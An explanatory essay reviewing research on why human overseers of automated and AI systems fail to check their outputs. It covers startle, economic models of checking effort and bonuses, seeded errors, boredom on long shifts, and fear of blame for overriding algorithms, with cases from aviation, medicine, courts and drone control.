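On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what followed in its 2012 final report. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy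 is to lower the nose, but the pilot mostly kept it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the pilots' first handling of the aircraft and in their failure to understand the situation. This is plausible for the first few seconds, when the pilot's movements were abrupt and excessive, but less convincing for the next four minutes, because a startle reaction soon passes.

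Confusing signals probably made recovery harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system treated its data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The two co-pilots also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The autopilot was far simpler than today's AI, but many AI systems hand over control in the same way. A system that disengages when its data stop making sense will hand over in the situations that are hardest to understand. The human then has to work out what is happening while still recovering from the surprise.

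### Emergency workers and AI

Recent research on emergency medicine comes closer to AI oversight, but it offers little evidence about fear. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 doctors and other medical providers from six US health systems. In each of 12 simulated cases, participants had limited time to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no help, in others a display summarised the important information, and in the rest the display also recommended a decision. The researchers set the recommendations themselves and made some of them wrong.

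Participants were more likely to decide correctly with both the summary and the recommendation than with no help. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant either. Neither made them slower. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had begun to form an opinion, so some used it to check their own reasoning. Others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them.

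This suggests that emergency staff can benefit from imperfect AI advice when they have little time. But participants did the experiment online and no child was in danger, so it tested time pressure more than acute stress. A frightened person might be less able to use the recommendation as a check.

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians about stress and AI. The clinicians described having tunnel vision in emergencies and falling back on their training. Many worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context or disrupt how a team keeps track of a patient. These worries were mostly about future systems, so the interviews are better evidence of how stress feels at work than of how it affects people's use of AI.

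Few experiments induce real fear in people who oversee AI. One of the closest is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues. A robot guided participants to a meeting room, making mistakes on the way with half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor and a fire alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes, although they could have left by the door they came in through. But nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. The experiment also lacked a non-emergency comparison group, so it cannot show whether fear made them more willing to follow.

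## When does checking stop being worth the overseer's effort?

An overseer who is rested, calm and well trained may still skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. Moray and Inagaki argued that checking less can be a sensible use of attention. Economists make a similar argument about pay, using models of what an overseer gains and loses from each check. These models predict that overseers will check less as AI improves, and that ordinary bonuses will do little to prevent it. Boredom also makes people stop watching, but higher pay does not necessarily relieve it.

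### The cost of a single check

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and can either accept it or work out an answer alone. The person receives a reward, γ, for a correct final answer and a penalty, β, for a wrong one. Working out an answer takes effort, λ, measured in the same units as the reward. P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that the person's own answer would be right.

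On average, accepting the AI's answer is worth

P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β

and working out the answer is worth

P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

The person does at least as well by accepting when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort cost nothing, the last term would be zero, and the person would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Suppose instead that someone is right 90% of the time, that working out an answer costs them the equivalent of 2 pence, and that a correct answer earns 6 pence with no penalty for a wrong one. The last term is then 0.02/0.06, or 0.33, so accepting is worthwhile once the AI is right 57% of the time. Adding a penalty of 34 pence for a wrong answer would shrink the term to 0.05 and raise the required accuracy to 85%.

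A person who follows this rule is neither careless nor mistaken about the AI. But γ and β measure only what is at stake for the overseer, and a wrong diagnosis usually harms the patient far more than it harms the doctor. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in work such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make effort burdensome and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement.

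Overseers rarely know either probability in the rule, and many can make a quick partial check, which the model does not include.

### A bonus for independent work

An employer could offset the cost of effort with a bonus, θ, for each answer that a person works out alone and gets right. The rule then becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H, about 2.2 pence in the example, exactly offsets the overseer's effort. With a larger bonus, some answers are worth working out even when the AI is more likely to be right.

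Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence whenever they chose to solve an image and got it right. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

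| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but the fixed bonus did not make them more accurate. Many participants seem to have gamed it by choosing to solve an image and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. The 45% in the table overstates this, because someone who solves an image honestly will often agree with the AI. But some participants said they chose to solve images for the bonus even when they thought the AI was right.

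The gain from the targeted bonus is less certain than it looks. The paper reports the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test could not distinguish a difference that small from chance, so the significance probably comes from how the researchers weighted participants. The fall in acceptance was more than ten times as large and is much more reliable.

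A targeted bonus also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. It gives overseers no extra reason to check wrong answers in which the AI has high confidence, and these may be the errors they most need to catch.

### Why better AI makes oversight more expensive

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that as an AI's faults become rarer, an employer has to pay more and more to keep someone checking for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer may then rationally delay using better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

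Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p, and the overseer chooses how much effort to put into finding it. In the simplest case, effort e is also the probability of catching an error, and the overseer's disutility from that effort is e²/2. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the overseer misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − e).

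If the employer pays a reward R for each correct output, the overseer's average gain is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e. The overseer therefore stops adding effort when the two are equal, at

e = pR

Suppose the amounts are in dollars, so that the effort of checking an output closely enough to catch every error is as bad for the overseer as losing 50 cents. The table shows what an employer would have to pay for an overseer who catches half the errors.

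| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 |

The effort costs the overseer only 12.5 cents in every row. The overseer earns nearly all the money from outputs that the AI would have got right anyway. At an error rate of 0.1%, an overseer who approves everything without looking earns an average of $499.50 per output, only 25 cents less than one who catches half the errors.

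Random spot checks don't solve this, because the AI is also right about nearly all the outputs the employer checks. More elaborate schemes, such as a large bonus for a perfect month, don't solve it either. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain any level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. For the most general schemes, however, they prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p (if the overseer values each extra dollar equally). That minimum triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple reward in the table rises a hundredfold, so a clever scheme might cost much less than the simple reward.

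The proof also assumes that pay cannot be negative. A flat wage with a $500 fine for each missed error would motivate the same effort at a low average cost, but few workers could afford the fine, and penalties can make overseers defensive.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, which raises the pay needed to make effort worthwhile.

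Oversight becomes cheaper if overseers can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI with an error rate of 0.1% makes all its errors in a recognisable 1% of its outputs. Its error rate within that group is 10%, so a reward of $5 for each correct output in the group would be enough to make checking worthwhile, and the overseer could ignore the rest.

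### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is for the employer to seed errors in a share of tasks, ρ, and pay a bonus, b, for each one that the overseer corrects. The expected bonus is ρbe, so the overseer chooses

e = ρb

The formula no longer includes the AI's own error rate. If an employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a $10 bonus for each one corrected, effort is again 0.5. The overseer corrects half the planted errors, so the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task (0.05 × 0.5 × $10), however good the AI becomes.

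In theory, an employer could get the same result by paying a bounty for each real error an overseer corrects. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $500 bounty would also cost 25 cents per task. But the overseer would collect it only once every 2,000 tasks on average, and many people would give up long before that. Seeding lets the employer pay smaller amounts much more often.

The result depends on several assumptions about the overseer:

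- They choose their effort rationally, and know how many errors the employer seeds and what each one pays.
- They can't recognise a seeded error without doing the check that would also reveal a real one.
- They can catch every error if they try hard enough.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. If seeded errors look artificial, overseers can collect the bonuses and approve everything else without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors convincing. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse the AI's past mistakes, which are harder to spot but limited in supply.

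The third assumption leaves out skill. Many programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment made extra checks and still missed the defect because they did not know what to look for. A bonus might only have made them run more of the same checks.

The model also leaves out false alarms. In data labelling, the work that Yin and colleagues had in mind, a worker earns the bonus only by supplying the right label. An overseer who only approves or rejects outputs could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the employer would have to reward correct approvals too. Seeding errors also takes work, because someone has to prepare them and remove the ones that overseers miss before they do any harm.

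The paper's own tests used existing survey and protein data and assumed that workers would act as the model predicts. The theory gives employers a good reason to try bonuses for catching seeded errors, but the tests don't show how well real overseers would respond to them.

### Does a less accurate AI keep people alert?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a less precise AI can lead to better decisions overall. In the model, a recruiter always makes the right decision after checking an application carefully, but checks only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. A more precise AI leaves fewer doubtful cases, so the recruiter checks fewer applications and misses some of the AI's remaining errors.

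Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so the applicants' real mathematical ability was known. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results exclude the first 12 applications, which were for practice.

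| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the less accurate AI clearly spent longer on each application, but they did not open significantly more sections of it. Their share of correct decisions was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The main evidence that they judged better is a ten-point score that also took their confidence into account, and the difference on that score was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

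Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out the bigger problem that recruiters using the better AI were right only 74% of the time, although the AI alone was right 85% of the time. They would have done better by following it every time, so they were, if anything, too vigilant. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, too, they should usually have accepted the AI's advice even if checking had taken no effort, because recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

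Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. If so, an employer could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without using a worse one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical model of how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort.

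The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking an AI they believe to be better, but it only weakly supports choosing a worse AI, especially when overseers are less accurate than the AI they check.

### What higher stakes change

Holstein and colleagues' rule predicts that people will rely less on AI when more depends on the answer, because a larger γ + β makes effort matter less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an early experiment that supports this prediction, in which people followed wrong AI advice less often when they could earn a bonus for doing the task well.

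Later results are more mixed. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people solved puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Consulting it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People still accepted most of the wrong advice, and Shaw and Nave conclude that a faulty AI reduced accuracy even with the incentives. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback,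 it isn't clear which of them helped.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether money would make people admit ignorance. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and used an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know.

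| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Said "I don't know", with AI | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, with AI | 11% | 16% |
| Questions on which they asked the AI (of six) | 5.3 | 4.5 |

With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and gave more right answers. But those who had both the AI and money at stake still lost about six cents per question on average, which they could have avoided by always saying they didn't know. A model of rational effort can explain this only if they greatly overestimated the AI. They probably did, because in a similar experiment access to the AI roughly doubled people's confidence in their answers. A bonus gives people a reason to check an answer they doubt, but they may not doubt an answer that sounds right.

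Extra effort can also fail to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus raised the accuracy of people working without assistance from 61% to 67% on items the AI got wrong. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance among people with AI assistance.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that higher stakes made people rely more on wrong advice. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group expected a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while the other expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate overall, and it made more errors when the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would have earned this group no bonus, because the AI was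 right 70% of the time and any bonus required 75% accuracy.

Johnson suggests that the task left people unsure of their own judgement, so those under pressure deferred to the AI. This explanation is tentative because the sample was small and the experiment changed both the money and the description of the disease at the same time. But it fits research cited by Holstein and colleagues, which found that bonuses improve work only on tasks where trying harder produces better results. Paying an overseer more is therefore most likely to help when the overseer could find the fault but usually doesn't bother to look.

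### Boredom on long, quiet shifts

In these models, an overseer stops checking because the reward is too small, but a bored overseer may find it hard to keep watching even when they want the reward. Military drone operators are familiar with this problem. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that shifts on the Predator, an armed American drone, could last up to 12 hours, and that operators spent most of that time waiting while automated systems kept the aircraft flying.

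Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) reproduced this kind of shift in a laboratory for *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Each participant spent four hours supervising four simulated drones that searched for targets. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They could read, eat, use the internet and talk to one another, and the researchers filmed them to see where their attention went.

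Participants were distracted almost half the time, even though the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card. MIT News reports that the simulation needed human input about 5% of the time, but that most people kept themselves busy in it 11% of the time. This extra activity is hard to explain if people simply want to avoid effort, and suggests that having nothing to do was unpleasant in itself.

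Distracted operators could still perform well. The top performer paid close attention for most of the session, but four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it. The second-best scored only 1% lower while regularly switching between the drones and other things. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. Alternatively, the best performers may have been more skilled and able to look away without hurting their scores much.

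The same laboratory then tried to teach this habit with chimes that reminded people, at a varying rate, to look at the screen. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested nine students in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and some participants found the reminders confusing when they were already watching.

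These students may not have needed much help. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, and most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but one person is too few to show that the chimes work for easily bored people.

An employer might therefore prefer to hire people who tolerate boredom, but the best and worst performers among the nine students were equally prone to it. In the earlier experiment, conscientiousness was common among the top performers. Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might be good at watching a nuclear reactor but might hesitate to fire a weapon.

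These findings apply best to overseers whose system alerts them when they need to act. The simulated drones regularly prompted their operators, so an operator reading a magazine could still respond in time. The safety driver in Tempe got no useful warning before the crash, and switching attention in that job would be dangerous however efficiently the driver did it.

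## Does fear of blame make overseers hesitate or defer?

An overseer who notices a probable fault may still let it through, because they could be blamed more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. The legal scholar Harry Surden gives the example of a judge who releases a defendant with a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the precise score the judge disregarded. A judge who follows a mistaken score can cite it in their defence.

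In the models of effort described earlier, a wrong answer had the same consequences for the overseer whether or not it agreed with the AI, but in Surden's example the consequences depend on what the AI recommended. The judge worries about criticism, discipline or a lawsuit, and can do so without the physical fear felt in an emergency.

### How blame moves the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this worry into a model. A judge estimates the probability, p, that a defendant will offend if released. Jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble has a cost of c₁, and releasing someone who offends has a cost of c₂. The judge keeps the expected cost as low as possible by jailing the defendant when

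p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, for any error the judge makes by going against the algorithm's recommendation. If the algorithm recommends jail, a mistaken release now costs the judge c₂ + Δ, and the threshold for jailing falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). If it recommends release, a mistaken jailing costs c₁ + Δ, and the threshold rises to (c₁ + Δ)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). The table shows both thresholds when c₁ is 1, c₂ is 4 and Δ is 5.

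| Algorithm recommends | Judge jails above this risk, without fear of blame | With fear of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Jail | 20% | 10% |
| Release | 20% | 60% |

The judge already counts the recommendation as evidence when estimating the risk. Fear of blame gives the recommendation extra weight that has nothing to do with the defendant.

In signal detection terms, fear of blame makes the overseer's response criterion stricter. If a false alarm normally costs an overseer A, and blame adds Δ, then an overseer who minimises expected costs raises c by

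ln[(A + Δ)/A] / d'

If blame makes a false alarm three times as bad for the overseer in the earlier example (d' = 2.5, c = 0.4), their c rises to about 0.84. Out of 10,000 outputs, they now catch 66 of the 100 faults instead of 80, and raise about 180 false alarms instead of about 500. For an overseer with a d' of 1, c would rise by 1.1. Fear of blame therefore most affects people who find it hard to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and doesn't affect someone who is certain of the answer.

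A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is also overriding the system, so the same fear of blame would lead the nurse to accept more false alerts.

How much harm this does depends on the advice. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. With the same costs as before, the average loss per case is as follows.

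| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Has no algorithm | 0.40 |
| Uses the advice without fear of blame | 0.20 |
| Never overrides a recommendation to jail | 0.23 |
| Never overrides any recommendation | 0.63 |

The algorithm's advice halves the loss if the judge combines it with what they know. A judge who follows every recommendation does worse than one with no algorithm, because the advice is designed to be combined with the judge's own evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could make the algorithm give the recommendation that judges follow too readily less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

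In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a decision that goes wrong if they followed the recommendation. A belief that the recommendation is usually right would also explain the result.

### Deferring, delaying, passing it up and playing safe

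Fear of blame can lead overseers to approve an AI system's action, delay the decision, pass it to someone else, or refuse. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run an unfamiliar command on a live database. The developer might approve it, reasoning that the company chose the agent and could hardly blame them for following its advice. They might put off the decision by rereading documentation that has already proved unhelpful, or ask a manager to decide. Or they might refuse a command that is probably harmless, because they would face an inquiry over a deleted database but not over a delayed task.

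How overseers respond to fear of blame depends on what they expect to be blamed for. Deferring to the system makes sense if overrides attract attention, and refusing needlessly makes sense if only accidents do. Overseers can also delay the decision or escalate it to someone else. Hit rates and false-alarm rates do not capture these responses, so evaluators would also have to record how long decisions take and who makes them. Escalation is often right if the other person knows more and there is time to ask.

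A fire commander may have to choose between sending a crew into a building that could collapse and leaving people inside it. Either choice could end in deaths, and the commander may have to answer for them. Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and colleagues found that commanders in this position can keep going over what might go wrong, or keep asking for information, long after this has stopped helping them choose. Psychologists who study emergency commanders call this kind of delay "decision inertia". The commanders are thinking hard, though they may appear to have frozen.

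In 2015 Alison and colleagues described a two-day simulated disaster with 194 participants from 14 agencies. Inertia set in when there was no deadline, when several agencies had to work together and when they lacked a clear common goal. The exercise did not involve AI, and it could not separate fear of blame from uncertainty about what to do. If the finding carries over to AI, it applies least to safety drivers, who have no time to deliberate. It is more likely to apply to a hospital committee that suspects its sepsis model is getting worse but has no deadline for switching it off.

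Passing a decision to a machine may protect people from blame less than passing it to a colleague. In an experiment reported in *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked experienced managers for a sales forecast after showing them advice from either a marketing expert or an AI. Managers who could share responsibility with their adviser were less focused on accuracy than those who could not. But they preferred to share it with a human, unless they saw the AI as socially competent, meaning easy to interact with. This suggests that people could be more inclined to shift blame to a chatbot that explains itself fluently than to a bare risk score, though the managers were adjusting forecasts, not overseeing a system that could hurt anyone.

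### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Nurses have given some of the most detailed accounts of pressure to follow AI. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, Beebe believed she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could be disciplined for a mistake. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection and added to the cost of care. The sepsis test was negative.

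The hospital disputed this account, saying that it recommended but did not require the blood test after an alert, and that it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the decision blatantly violated standards of care. Beebe may have misunderstood the rules, or managers may have applied them more strictly than the hospital said. Either way, an expectation of blame seems to have influenced the decision.

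Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how an alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. The charge nurse repeated the order, citing the alert. A doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital did not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

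A protocol turned the software's alert into an order, so Hart had to defy a colleague as well as go against the alert. Hart also had a visible reason to refuse, which a nurse with only a vague feeling that an alert was wrong would not have. The matter ended well partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

These are individual cases, told mainly by the nurses. Beebe is also a representative of the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union. The union, which campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. The table shows what those nurses said about overriding it.

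| Could they override the AI? | Share of the 24% |
|---|---|
| Yes | 17% |
| Only with permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% |
| No | 31% |

About 7% of all respondents therefore reported both a harmful prompt and a ban on overriding it, and another 8% needed permission to override one. Becker's Hospital Review does not explain how the union reached the nurses. If they volunteered, those with complaints about AI may have been more likely to answer, so the figures cannot show how common the problem is among American nurses. The figures also depend on the nurses' own view of what was best for the patient, and the AI may have been right in some cases.

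In 2024 National Nurses United ran another survey, with responses from more than 2,300 nurses and union members. At hospitals that used software to score a patient's risk or likely outcome, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score. This complaint is narrower, since a nurse who can't change a score may still be free to ignore it.

A nurse may also have to act on an alert just to show it was wrong. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that bedside staff had to assess every one. This takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said its care teams make the decisions and that it tests its AI tools rigorously.

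### Would people really blame the overseer?

Two preregistered experiments with about 4,000 American adults suggest that the public does not assign blame the way a judge or nurse who fears being blamed for overriding an algorithm might expect. Participants read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation or rejected its advice to send the driver to prison.

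In the first experiment, participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice. Blame rose by 9% of the scale when the judge had followed the advice and by 6% when the judge had rejected it, but the difference was not significant. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. The effects in the second experiment followed the same pattern but were smaller and no longer significant.

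Participants differed, however, in how much they blamed the judge for rejecting the algorithm's advice. Those with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. An overseer who answers to a board of doctors or engineers may therefore be right to expect more blame for an override than the general public would assign. Participants who blamed a judge for following the algorithm often thought the judge should have used more independent judgement.

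The experiments tested only reactions to a judge who was too lenient, not to one who jailed someone needlessly on an algorithm's advice. Few people may ever hear of a case of needless jailing. A judge also has far more authority than a nurse, and a nurse's career depends on managers and licensing boards more than on public opinion.

Fear of blame can change overseers' behaviour even when it is mistaken, because they act on what they expect. An overseer who never overrides the system doesn't find out how their employer would have reacted. Clinicians interviewed by the Wall Street Journal warned that colleagues who are penalised for an override will rely on the AI more, and a few stories of such penalties could influence people who have never been penalised.

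People may also expect to blame themselves. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked participants to imagine being new employees whose report had disappointed a client. They had written it with help from a senior analyst or an AI tool, after seeing which of the two others in the company used. Participants reported more regret when they had gone against the company's usual practice. On average they also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, though less so when AI was the norm. An overseer who overrides an AI whose output everyone else at work accepts might feel the same regret after a mistake. This is an extrapolation, since the participants imagined choosing a source of help rather than overriding an AI.

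### When accountability improves checking

Holding overseers less accountable may reduce their fear of blame, but experiments on older automation suggest that accountability can also make people check more carefully. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier work on automation bias, and told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Only those two kinds of accountability had this benefit, so an employer who holds overseers accountable only for how fast they clear a queue should not expect the same result.

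*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable for their performance, who seem to have relied less on the poor aid.

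In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only after the main analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say that they feel accountable. Still, being told they are accountable plausibly adds little for people who are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

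Whether accountability leads to better checking or to defensive choices seems to depend on what people think their audience wants. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, don't know what their audience prefers, and expect questions about how they reached the decision. People who know the audience's preference tend to give that answer, and people who don't learn they are accountable until after they decide tend to defend what they did. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla likewise note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

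If a hospital reviews every sepsis alert that nurses dismiss but none that they accept, nurses can infer which answer it prefers, and overriding an alert carries a personal penalty much like Δ in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If the hospital instead reviewed a random sample of accepted and dismissed alerts and asked what the nurse had checked, nurses could not avoid questions by agreeing with the software.

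Research on sales forecasting supports part of this reasoning. Aschauer and colleagues cite a study in which forecasters made fewer and smaller changes to a computer's forecast when they had to explain them in writing. Requiring explanations could improve forecasts if most of the changes were bad, but in AI oversight it would also discourage the overrides that the overseer is there to make.

### Feeling responsible without much control

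People who have little choice may feel less responsible for what happens. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each one, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever participants did.

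Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood the situation less well. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference, so a small amount of choice seems to have been enough to preserve a sense of responsibility.

The group with one option also made better and faster decisions, largely because the experiment was designed so that the remaining action was always the right one until the last situation. If the AI had sometimes blocked the right action, the only useful thing these participants could have done was reject what was left. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in only 44 of 2,800 decisions. The experiment does not show whether feeling less responsible made anyone less careful, since the researchers asked about responsibility only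 at the end. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had raised that concern about military systems, arguing that decision support could erode accountability by weakening users' sense of moral agency.

People may hold an overseer responsible for a failure even when the overseer had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company that built it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, where public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them in a confusing situation.

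The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The NTSB faulted both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, however, so she had more control than the term implies. The case shows how unevenly the law can distribute blame, but not that an innocent person was blamed for a machine's failure.

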